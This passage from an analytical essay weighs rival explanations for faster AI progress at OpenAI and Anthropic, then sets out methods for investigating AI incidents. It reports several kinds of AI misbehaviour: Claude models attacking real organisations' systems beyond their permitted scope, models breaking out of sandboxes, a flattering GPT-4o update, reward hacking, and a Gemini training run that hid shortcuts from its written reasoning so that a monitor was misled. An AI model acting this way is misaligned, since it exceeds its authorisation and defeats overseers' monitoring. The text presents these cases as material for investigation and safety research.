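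gw guesses from the labels on OpenAI's chart that five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2. Outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months. That leaves time for OpenAI to fix its problems, apply the stored research and scale up in a few overlapping steps with computing power it had not yet used. gw calls this explanation "the null hypothesis to beat" and says METR should have included it, but does not claim that it is definitely what happened.

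gw gave no forecast, but the account implies one. If the loss stayed flat for two years while research went on, the fall since February contains two years of stored progress and nine months of new progress. At 0.156 a year, that fall is about 0.117. Spread over 2.75 years, it comes to 0.043 a year. If the loss was in fact falling by 0.022 a year during the stall, OpenAI had less progress in store, and the normal rate must be higher, about 0.059.

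So once the backlog runs out, the loss should fall by roughly 0.02 to 0.03 every six months, compared with 0.08 if the present pace continues. Some of the fall probably came from larger training runs, in which case the normal rate of research progress is lower still. The explanation also needs a date by which the backlog runs out, because without one, another year of steep decline would still be consistent with it.

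The third explanation, AI-assisted research, has a plausible mechanism. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of published training methods and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Over those years, better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better model designs and training methods cut it by a factor of 3.7.

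Patel and Han cite a remark by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that many of these data improvements seem like ones automated researchers could find by training models on different data and comparing the results. Their own models were tiny by current standards, and they think data quality may matter less in large ones. Their result makes it plausible that AI could speed up pretraining, but doesn't show that it had by February 2026.

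OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects AI's largest effect to come later. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that he thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms, with AI contributing, could come as early as 2027. AI may already have made a smaller contribution, but his view is weak support for the idea that AI caused most of the 2026 fall.

The curve doesn't show whether a backlog or AI-assisted research sped up progress, but OpenAI might be able to tell from its records. It could train two small models with equal compute, one using GPT-5.2's methods and data and the other using GPT-6.2's. Any gap between them would come from better methods and data rather than bigger training runs. OpenAI could then look up when its researchers first proposed and tested each improvement. A backlog is more likely if most of the improvements date from 2024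 and 2025, and AI-assisted research is more likely if most came from experiments that AI ran in 2026.

### Why OpenAI's capability scores didn't turn too

If OpenAI's models suddenly got much better at predicting text, their scores on tests of ability should also have started rising faster. In a note of 5 December 2026, which Techkoll summarises, METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich found no matching break in the ECI or in the METR Capability Index (MCI), METR's own combined score. The MCI appears in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

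The note suggests that a model's ability depends both on how well it predicts text and on how well it uses extra output tokens, for instance to reason at length. Both indices let models use many tokens, so scores can rise while the loss stays the same. The balance between the two factors has also varied among OpenAI's models. The three researchers offer this only as a possible explanation, and METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its research reports.

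There is good evidence that ability can rise without the loss falling. Lorica reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. That gap is larger than the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 on the ECI. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on that stage at all. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also wrote that large-scale reinforcement learning had raised ECI scores a great deal while barely changing the loss.

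The puzzle is reversed in 2026, when the loss fell quickly but ability didn't improve any faster. For the note's explanation to work, OpenAI's gains from better use of tokens must have shrunk by about as much as its gains from pretraining grew, and at the same time. That could happen if OpenAI moved staff and compute from token use to pretraining. But only one of these two gains has been measured, so the explanation could fit almost any curves for loss and ability.

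One test would be to give older and newer OpenAI models the same questions with a small, fixed allowance of output tokens. If the note is right, scores under that limit should turn upwards in early 2026, as the loss turned downwards. If they don't, it becomes more likely that the fall in loss came from a measurement error or was mostly confined to OpenAI's own code.

The effect on ability may also be too small to see yet. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, record ECI scores rise by 10.5 points in nine months. Doubling that pace would have added another 10.5 points, which would stand out against a typical error of 2 points. A 25% increase would have added only 2.6 points, which analysts could easily miss. The lack of a break in the ECI trend therefore limits how much the better pretraining can have mattered so far. It does little to show whether a backlog or AI-assisted research was the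 cause, because the loss really fell under both explanations.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR had far better access at Anthropic. Between August and October 2026, a team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks there, reviewing internal data and holding about fifteen interviews (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). The team compared Anthropic's recent progress with the period between March 2024 and October 2025. On clearly defined tasks, it concluded, the company's models were now probably getting better at about double the earlier pace, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times that pace. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, so outsiders can examine little beyond the benchmark scores.

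Those scores come from AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. In METR's main analysis, they have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that this interval covers only the error in each model's score, not the uncertainty about which models to include. Other versions of the analysis, such as those with a different assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. A ratio of 1.1 would leave almost no acceleration to explain, and METR said most of these versions fitted the data about equally well.

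When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Such an index estimates benchmark difficulty and model ability together, so adding other companies' models can change Anthropic's scores. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the acceleration is illusory, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

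Unreleased models explain why METR's estimate seems to clash with the scores of Mythos Preview's successors, which fitted a single step better than continued acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that a one-off step at Mythos Preview could explain the results of the public models but not those of the internal models. Adding recent models raised METR's estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

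The internal models are a fair test of the single-jump explanation, because that explanation came from public scores. They may add less new information than their number suggests, because dprkay infers from matching dates that two of them are other versions of models Anthropic released. They are evidence against a jump alone, but not against the combination dprkay favours, a jump followed by a steeper slope. In that combination, the slope after Mythos Preview is 1.63 times the old one.

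METR then made a rougher judgement that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. One researcher told METR that staff used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now try far more with AI.

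A second researcher, however, said hiring was probably the biggest factor. dprkay counts two mentions of hiring among the eleven researchers METR quoted, and another of the eleven favoured a non-AI factor whose name Anthropic redacted. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence about how much AI contributed to the speedup, and that Anthropic's staff did not agree on it.

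In informal polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave the polls little weight, and even if the figure is accurate, the overall pace could have only doubled. Suppose staff work took up 55% of the time needed to develop a model, and everything else, such as waiting for training runs, took as long as before. A 12-fold speedup in staff work would then only halve the total time.

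The dates fit poorly with an explanation based mainly on AI. METR's acceleration begins in October 2025, before Anthropic had released even Claude Opus 4.5, and better AI tools take months to affect the next model. METR accepts that other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, so on its account those factors started the acceleration and AI later took over. Yet a single straight line fits the scores since October 2025 reasonably well. dprkay suggests that the pace was more like 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached twice that rate only recently, which would fit a growing contribution from AI. The error bars are too wide to show whether the slope has changed again.

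In METR's favour, its team does not seem to have been trying to find this result. Mowshowitz reports that the team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had forecast a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The attribution also matters for policy because METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

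### One speedup per company

The rival explanation does not depend on help from AI. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong discussion thread, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist examines why the pace of record ECI scores roughly doubled in 2024. Looking at the companies separately, nostalgebraist found that the doubling reflected an acceleration at OpenAI, which then held the record for a while. Anthropic's pace did not change in 2024 but roughly doubled in late 2025, a change nostalgebraist can see in public ECI scores without any internal models.

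Each company has sped up only once, to about twice its original pace. If AI-assisted research had doubled an already doubled pace, the record scores would now be rising four times as fast as they did originally. Nobody credited AI coding agents with the 2024 speedup, because agents were not yet good enough. The usual explanation was reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, and nostalgebraist asks why the same cause, arriving a year later, shouldn't explain Anthropic's speedup.

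This idea is attractive because it explains one doubling with a cause already associated with another. Its weak point is that Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, eight months before METR's break. The explanation therefore has to rest on how much reinforcement learning Anthropic did, and outsiders don't know when that increased. Anthropic's training records would date the increase independently of the graph.

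METR's findings are only limited evidence against this explanation. The team ruled out faster growth in training compute, but Anthropic could have moved a larger share of its compute into reinforcement learning while the total grew at its usual rate. METR did see compute figures for the separate stages of training, so it may have checked this. The unreleased models suggest a lasting change rather than a one-time jump, but nostalgebraist also describes a lasting change. Both sides can agree that something other than AI mattered in late 2025, but they differ over what has kept the pace up since.

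A defender of METR's view could answer the "four times" argument by saying that the boost from reinforcement learning wears off and that AI assistance has replaced it. Around the time of GPT-5, a commenter on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* forecast such a fading boost, suggesting that developers were quickly raising reinforcement learning to the scale of pretraining. If that acceleration soon stopped, the commenter expected a one-time effect that would move the long-term trend forward by less than a year. dprkay suspects that reinforcement learning already uses so much of the training compute that its share may be unable to double again. However, nostalgebraist finds that OpenAI's pace has stayed roughly constant since its speedup.

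OpenAI is a useful comparison because it scaled up reinforcement learning early and relies heavily on AI in its research. If AI help alone could double a company's pace, OpenAI's ECI scores should have sped up a second time in 2026, but METR's December note found no break to match the one in the loss. This is evidence against AI help being a large, general cause.

It doesn't count for much, because the help may be too recent. From a graph OpenAI published, dprkay estimates that spending on AI tokens by a researcher at the 90th percentile doubled between 10 July and 15 August 2026, to about $7,500 a day. Models that benefited from that spending may not appear until 2027.

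### Anthropic's loss curve as a partial test

On 4 December Kaplan published Anthropic's pretraining loss. None of the explanations above drew on it, so it can serve as an out-of-sample test. The test is only partial, because no one who proposed those explanations had forecast the shape of the loss curve, and because the two companies measured loss on different text, so their rates of decline can't be compared directly. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the speed-up is less clear than OpenAI's. This may be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling.

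The backlog explanation does fairly well on this test. A company that never stalled has no stored progress to release, so its loss should turn less sharply, and Anthropic's did. But a backlog at OpenAI can't explain why Anthropic's loss turned at all. AI-assisted research could explain a turn at both companies, though not why OpenAI's was so much sharper.

Suppose progress at Anthropic was 80% likely to speed up at least somewhat under the AI-assisted research explanation, and 50% likely under the backlog explanation, which implies nothing about Anthropic's own research. The likelihood ratio would then be 1.6 to 1 in favour of AI-assisted research. This ratio leaves out the sharper speed-up at OpenAI, which favours the backlog explanation.

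Kaplan's point about reinforcement learning allows a more specific test, because it implies that reinforcement learning should raise ECI scores without changing the loss. The table compares the two measures.

| Company and period | Pretraining loss | ECI scores |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 and 2025 | Nearly flat, except for GPT-4.5 | Sped up about twofold |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Fell 4 to 10 times faster | No matching break |
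| Anthropic, 2024 to autumn 2025 | Kept falling | No speedup |
| Anthropic, since autumn 2025 | Seems to have fallen faster in 2026 | Sped up about twofold |

OpenAI's first speedup matches what we would expect from reinforcement learning. Anthropic's fits less well. Its ECI scores rose as nostalgebraist's explanation implies, but its loss apparently fell faster too, which reinforcement learning can't explain. The faster fall in loss may have a separate cause. If METR is right that Anthropic's training compute did not grow faster, the most likely cause is better data or methods, unless Anthropic moved compute from reinforcement learning back to pretraining. AI, newly hired researchers or both could have produced those improvements.

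None of the three explanations accounts for everything in the table. Reinforcement learning doesn't explain the 2026 loss figures, and a backlog at OpenAI wouldn't explain Anthropic's results. AI-assisted research could explain most of what happened in 2026, but it needs an extra assumption to explain why OpenAI's ECI scores did not rise faster. A combination of all three would fit the whole table, but a combination with that many adjustable parts can usually be made to fit any results.

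### Forecasts that would separate the explanations

The next few ECI scores may do little to resolve the dispute about Anthropic. If AI assistance and reinforcement learning would each keep progress at twice the old rate, both explanations predict a gain of about 15 points in six months. Only a further acceleration would clearly favour the AI-assistance explanation. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent such an acceleration over the next year, but METR did not publish forecasts for future models.

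Trends in Anthropic's models could help test the explanations sooner. dprkay calculates that Anthropic's smaller Opus models have been gaining 34.8 points a year and its larger Mythos models 27 to 29, so the two trend lines will soon cross unless one changes. If the Opus line flattens, the smaller models were probably catching up by learning from the larger models' answers. If the Mythos line steepens instead, frontier progress really is accelerating.

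An experiment would distinguish the explanations better. Suppose Anthropic's researchers went back to the AI tools of 2024 for six months. If AI causes 80% of the acceleration, the gain over that period should drop from about 15 points to about 9. If reinforcement learning is responsible, the gain should stay near 15. With typical errors of 2 points in each score, a result that matched either forecast would favour that explanation by roughly 9 to 1. A company is unlikely to give up its tools for that long, but it could randomly choose some research projects to run without them and compare how much each group's changes improve a small model trained with a fixed amount of compute.

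The last table gives the main forecasts. "Stated" marks a forecast that a supporter of the explanation has made, and "inferred" marks one that follows from the explanation.

| Explanation | Next models from the same company | Other companies | AI help fixed at its 2024 level | Training compute fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted research | Stated by Pachocki: a possible burst of training advances as early as 2027. Inferred: the present pace continues or increases | Inferred: they speed up once they use equally strong AI | Inferred: Anthropic drops to about 1.2 times its old pace | Inferred: progress stays faster than before |
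| Backlog and compute catch-up at OpenAI | Inferred: the fall in loss slows to 0.04–0.06 a year or less | Inferred: no sharp turn without an earlier stall | Inferred: little change | Inferred: a smaller fall, from stored research only |
| Measurement fault at OpenAI | Inferred: the turn shrinks or disappears on other text | Inferred: no shared turn on a common test | Inferred: no change | Inferred: the turn remains on the original test |
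| Reinforcement learning, lasting effect | Inferred: Anthropic keeps its present pace, with no second doubling | Inferred: each doubles its pace once, after scaling up reinforcement learning | Inferred: little change | Inferred: ECI gains slow unless reinforcement learning gets a larger share |
| Reinforcement learning, one-time effect | Stated in a comment on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*: a total gain worth less than a year. Inferred: the old pace then returns | Inferred: the same temporary boost | Inferred: little change | Inferred: the boost ends sooner |

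## Testing explanations of AI incidents

Analysts can compare dozens of models to explain a capability trend, but an incident may happen only once, with many possible causes present at once. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, describes four cases in which Claude models attacked real organisations during security tests. In each case the test environment had an unintended internet connection, and the model was told that there was none. The instructions also didn't specify which systems were off limits, and the models ran without the usual safeguards against cyberattacks. In two cases the assigned task became impossible partway through. Removing any one of these conditions might have prevented the attack, so an investigator could reasonably call any of them the cause.

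Investigators also know the outcome of the incident they are explaining, and hindsight affects experienced professionals as well as the students in Fischhoff's experiments. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, asked 112 anaesthetists to judge the treatment in 21 cases in which a patient was injured. They wrote a second version of each case that kept the treatment the same but changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, or the reverse. The share of ratings that the treatment was appropriate fell by 31 percentage points when the injury became permanent and rose by 28 points when it became temporary. Similarly, a decision to release an AI model is likely to look more careless if serious harm followed.

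The causes that investigators find also tend to reflect their assumptions, and the organisation then fixes those causes. *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel, 2009) compared eight manuals for accident investigators. All eight assumed that accidents come from chains of events combined with hidden weaknesses, and they generally directed attention to people, technology, organisation and information. The study did not give one accident to several teams, so it can't show how much their findings would differ. AI companies have the same problem, because a network engineer will tend to look for a wrong setting and a training team for a badly designed reward. Anthropic first explained its incidents mainly as operational failures, and six weeks later mainly as faults in the models' reasoning.

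### From a log to a forecast

Investigators can protect themselves from a premature story by working in a fixed order:

1. Establish the timeline from logs before asking anyone what went wrong.
2. List rival causes, including the null explanation that the system often behaves this way and nobody had noticed.
3. Reproduce the behaviour and record how often it appears.
4. Remove one suspected cause at a time and leave everything else alone.
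5. Look for cases in which the suspected cause was present and nothing went wrong.
6. Forecast where the behaviour will recur, what a repair will change and what it will leave unchanged.

Investigators need to rerun an incident repeatedly to test an explanation of it, because AI models vary from run to run. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of reruns. An investigator removes a suspected cause, reruns the test 20 times and sees no misbehaviour. Even if the removal had no effect, there would be a 36% chance of this result, since 0.95²⁰ is about 0.36. The investigator would need 59 clean reruns to bring that chance below 5%.

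Removing one cause at a time can mislead in two ways. If an incident needs both a wrong network setting and a reckless model, removing either one prevents it, so two teams can each conclude that they have found the cause. If either of two training changes alone is enough to make a model misbehave, removing just one changes nothing, so both look harmless. The investigator then has to test combinations. Testing every combination of four suspected causes takes 16 versions of the system, whereas removing them one at a time takes five, including the original.

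For incidents, the equivalent of the two-way test for price jumps is to check the cases where nothing went wrong. If an outage followed a late software change, for example, the investigator should use routine records to count how many late changes caused no trouble.

### OpenAI's flattering update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more *sycophantic*. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

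OpenAI explained the problem twice in a week. It first promised better training techniques and more guardrails in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A forum post, also titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), quotes OpenAI's diagnosis that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". On 2 May, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a more complicated account. The update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial separately, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

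OpenAI observed the flattery in live use, and its account doesn't mention any attempt to recreate it by retraining the model. It removed the whole update at once, which was sensible with so many people using the product, but the removal shows only that something in the update was responsible. OpenAI inferred the role of the thumbs-up reward, the weakening of the main signal and the combined effect, and called these explanations an "early assessment".

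OpenAI's explanation for the flattery would be fairly easy to test. If the main reward signal had become too weak, restoring its influence while keeping every other change should reduce the flattery. Leaving out only the memory change should make little difference, because OpenAI had no evidence that memory broadly increases sycophancy. The company often tests adjustments separately before it combines them, so it may already have had suitable models. Its release process had no test for sycophancy at the time, but it could run a new test on the old models. If the models with single adjustments scored normally and only the combined model scored badly, that would support the explanation, because the results could easily have been different.

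OpenAI also explained why it had missed the problem. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because standard tests looked good and a small group of users liked it. The company later wrote that the testers' impressions "were hinting at something important". That may be true, but OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and testers may have had doubts about the others as well. Their doubts about this update were a useful warning only if they didn't have similar doubts about every update. Old test notes could show whether they did.

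### Three faults at the same time

Causes are easier to remove when they are in the software that runs a model, because engineers don't have to retrain it. Between early August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the complaints at first looked like normal variation. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* describes the three separate faults that caused them. One sent some requests to the wrong servers, another put odd characters or broken code into answers, and a third made the system choose lower-quality responses too often.

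Overlapping causes are hard to find because fixing one may seem to have no effect. Suppose one fault produces 60 bad answers an hour and two others produce 20 each. An engineer who fixes one of the smaller faults still sees 80 bad answers an hour, and may conclude that the fault was irrelevant and restore the old code. The symptoms also differed, so anyone looking for a single cause of every complaint would not have found one.

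Another possible explanation was that Anthropic had quietly reduced quality to save computing power. In *Anthropic*, a blog post about the company's report, Willison quotes the company's denial that it ever reduces quality because of demand or server load. If Anthropic were saving computing power, answers should get worse when traffic is heavy, on every kind of hardware. If a software fault were the cause, the problem should begin on the day of a particular change, affect only the servers that received that change and end when engineers remove the fault. In *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, a set of notes on the report, snowan dates the first fault to 5 August and notes that Claude runs on three kinds of hardware, each with its own optimisations.

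According to Anthropic's report, 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 were misdirected at first, but the share rose to 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August, after a routine change to how the company balanced traffic between servers. An outsider who noticed that answers got worse after the change might well have seen this as proof of deliberate savings.

Anthropic fixed each fault separately. The 12 September entry in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), records that it had found the causes, deployed the fixes and saw no continuing problems. It closed the incident five days later. This is much stronger evidence than OpenAI had, although Anthropic's reproduction of the faults was incomplete. For example, it couldn't reproduce the response-selection fault on Sonnet 4, and removed the suspect code from that model as a precaution.

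The weakest claim is that users' problems came from "infrastructure bugs alone". Finding three faults doesn't rule out a fourth cause, and some people complain about any popular product in any month, especially after reading that others have noticed a decline. Anthropic could check this by looking at complaints from users whose requests never reached a faulty server. If those complaints also rose in August, something else contributed, even if it was only publicity.

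### A diagnosis that Anthropic withdrew

A much more thorough investigation of the 2026 security incidents overturned the first explanation. On 30 July Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three cases in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems during capture-the-flag exercises, where the task was to find a hidden piece of information on a practice machine. Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to operational failures than to bad behaviour by the models, which appeared to have mistaken the real internet for part of the simulation. It based this on the models' written reasoning, which often described the surroundings as simulated. By September the company had found a fourth incident and regretted basing such a strong claim on what the models said about themselves.

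Anthropic tested the July explanation by *resampling*. It cut off a transcript at a chosen point, edited what the model had just seen or thought, let the model continue many times and counted how often it carried on with the attack. If the model attacked only because it thought the target was a simulation, evidence that the target was real should have stopped it.

| Model | What Anthropic added | Carried on without it | Carried on with it |
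|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Signs that the network was real | about 45% | about 45% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the host was on the public internet | about 45% | 0% by the original route |
| Internal research model | A thought stating that the situation was real | 94.5% | 0% |
| Internal research model | A neutral thought | 94.5% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A record showing a long-established business | 69% | 67% |
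| Claude Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | 69% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | An operator's note prohibiting access | 69% | 0% |

The first row is the worst result for the July explanation. The added signs raised the share of replays in which Mythos 5 wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it carried on just as often. A plain statement that the target was real stopped the original plan, although in 22% of replays the model then looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. So whether the target was real made some difference to Mythos 5, but only when the evidence left no room for doubt. Anthropic now attributes the incident to recklessness and to biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue.

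Another experiment supports the first part of that diagnosis. Anthropic showed the outputs that Mythos 5 had received during the incident, one at a time, to fresh copies of the same model. The copies judged 79% of them to be probable signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly treated the evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. The model was evidently able to recognise the signs, so lack of ability can't be the main explanation, and something about being in the middle of the task made the difference.

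Anthropic suspected that Mythos 5 kept going because of momentum, the tendency to continue a course of action because it has already begun. It inserted a reminder into replays that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, in 55% when it had taken one more turn since the reminder, and in 40% when it had taken three. It never stopped without a reminder. Momentum predicts this pattern, but so does the possibility that the model gives less weight to older instructions. Anthropic could distinguish the two explanations by replacing the turns after the reminder with unrelated text of the same length.

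Opus 4.7's incident looked similar from outside but had a different cause. The model's reasoning included explicit statements that the company it had found was real, so more evidence of this made no difference. The model had assumed that it had permission, and signs that it didn't cut its activity by two-thirds. Most of the remaining activity was reading pages or data without changing anything. An investigator who tested only one model and applied the result to the others would have recommended the wrong fix for at least one of them.

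A single log can reveal little about how a model usually behaves. Near the end of its transcript, the internal research model recognised a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the log alone could give the false impression that the model was cautious once it knew the facts. The neutral thought in the table, which served as a placebo, raised the figure to 14% although it contained nothing about whether the target was real. Part of the effect of editing a model's reasoning may therefore come from the interruption itself. The thought that the situation was real raised the figure to 100%, far more than an interruption could explain.

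That model's original target had shut down automatically, which left it with an impossible task and no way to give up. Anthropic replayed the incident with an added command for ending the task without a penalty. In every replay, the model gave up within four turns of finding that the target was gone. Anthropic has not yet run this kind of test on the fourth incident, which appears from its log to involve the same problem. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its exercise, failed because of a configuration error and tried seven more times.

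### Rebuilding the incident

Resampling starts in the middle of a transcript, after the model has already taken some actions, so Anthropic also built simulated exercises from scratch, in which the only solution was outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic notes that these rates are probably too high, because the AI system running the exercise was actively trying to provoke bad behaviour. The comparison between models is therefore more useful than any single figure.

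The simulated exercises show that the harmful behaviour can recur, but they are a poor test of whether the model would also do it on a network it took to be real, which is what they were meant to find out. All the models that caused severe harm said that their surroundings were fake in some way, and this time they were right. A team at Google DeepMind has found that Gemini sometimes takes undesired actions more often when it reasons that a test is contrived, typically because it treats the test as a puzzle or as a simulation without consequences. Some of Mythos 5's 82% may have the same cause.

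Anthropic then tested its diagnosis outside security work. If Mythos 5 is reckless in general, it should overstep boundaries there too. Anthropic set ordinary programming and data tasks that models could finish only by probing or breaking out of their *sandbox*, the closed environment meant to contain them. Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs, so the diagnosis passed this test. But Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older model that wasn't involved in any of the four incidents, tried in 70%. In its text, Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst of its models on this test, but its chart contradicts this. A tendency to cross boundaries may be common among these models. If so, the incidents happened partly because of which models were running when the network was misconfigured.

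The investigation also explained why one of Anthropic's monitors, an AI model that reads transcripts for signs of dangerous behaviour, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. Anthropic suspected that Mythos 5's written reasoning had led the monitor to treat everything as simulated, so it deleted the reasoning and kept the actions. The monitor then flagged about half of them. Because only the reasoning changed, this test isolates the suspected cause better than any other in the account.

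### Looking for the cause in training

Explaining what Mythos 5 did in one transcript does not show why training produced a model that would do it. Anthropic tested several hypotheses about this and found no single root cause.

One explanation was that reinforcement learning had taught the model to argue its way around rules because doing so earned rewards. If so, the behaviour should become more common as training goes on. Anthropic counted mild cases, in which a model recognised a rule and then argued that it could ignore it. For Mythos 5, these cases fell from 3.4% of episodes early in training to 2.0% late in training. This counts against the explanation, although Anthropic isn't sure that the mild cases have much to do with the severe one.

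Another explanation was that Mythos 5 had become used to fake websites during training, where it sometimes excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that nothing was real. Early in training, it made this excuse more often than any other model Anthropic checked. By the end of training, Opus 5 had a slightly higher estimated rate (0.21% in the relevant tasks, compared with 0.14%), yet it behaved much better in the simulated security exercise. The excuse may have contributed to the problem, but its final rate doesn't predict which model will cause harm.

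The best evidence concerns training that Anthropic left out. Anthropic had prepared exercises that rewarded the model for accepting failure when an obstacle was legitimate, but it worried that they made the model lazy. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these exercises and one without. Employees found the version without them much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The comparison wasn't clean, because the released version also had a new penalty for asking unnecessary questions, which might have made it less inclined to check whether it had permission.

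Anthropic later resumed training from a midway checkpoint with a wider set of these exercises. It scored the models for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 is best. The checkpoint averaged about 5.2, the released Mythos 5 about 4.1 and the new version about 2.8. So adding the exercises probably reduces biased reasoning, at least in simulations. Anthropic doesn't report testing the new version on the transcript of the original incident, so any claim that it would have behaved better there is an inference.

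Researchers can also add a suspected cause and see whether the behaviour appears. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of a separate incident, in which OpenAI's models had attacked the AI company Hugging Face. None of the eight production models tested carried out the attack. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to *reward hack*, which means earning rewards through shortcuts that defeat the purpose of a task, did so in 38% of runs. Reward hacking can therefore be enough to produce such an attack, but this result doesn't show that it caused the real one, since OpenAI's models were trained differently.

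### Comparing cases with and without the cause

Google had a similar question about a cause in training and could compare two training runs. In one run, the training process had access to the model's written reasoning and put pressure on it. The concern is that such pressure teaches a model to keep taking shortcuts but stop mentioning them.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) for a small training run that wasn't part of any production model. As training went on, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features that suggest shortcuts became 26% more frequent in its solutions. The share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

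If the 26% increase reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end. The number the model didn't mention rose roughly fourfold, from about 11 to 46, while the number it did mention fell only from about 89 to 80. The 61% drop therefore measures how much the model talked about shortcuts, and greatly overstates the drop in the number it disclosed. Anyone monitoring the model by searching for suspicious words would have thought its behaviour was improving when it was getting worse.

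Something else in training could have produced the figures from a single run. Another known cause is a *KL penalty*, which discourages a model from drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that models trained with a KL penalty learned to take shortcuts while their reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem. Shortcuts that a model's reasoning doesn't mention are therefore not enough to show that training put pressure on that reasoning.

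Google's second run makes its explanation much more convincing. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the model's reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts at a roughly constant rate. If the two runs had otherwise identical settings, this nearly rules out causes they shared, including a KL penalty. But the quoted comparison covers only the wording, so it supports the explanation of why the model mentioned shortcuts less better than the explanation of why it took more of them.

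Researchers could vary a social cause in the same way. Suppose they find that teams of AI agents overlook more safety problems than a single agent does, and they attribute this to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. If their only evidence is that agents in teams check less, they have merely redescribed the unsafe behaviour. But the explanation also implies that making one agent responsible for safety should help much more than adding a group chat, which gives agents more chances to notice a problem without making anyone responsible for it. The researchers could test each change separately.

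If only the safety lead helped, that would favour diffusion of responsibility over poor communication. But there is a simpler explanation: appointing a lead might remind the whole team that safety matters. Researchers could test this by giving every agent the same text about safety, naming a lead in only half of the teams and seeing whether those teams do better.

### Rare events and repairs that work for other reasons

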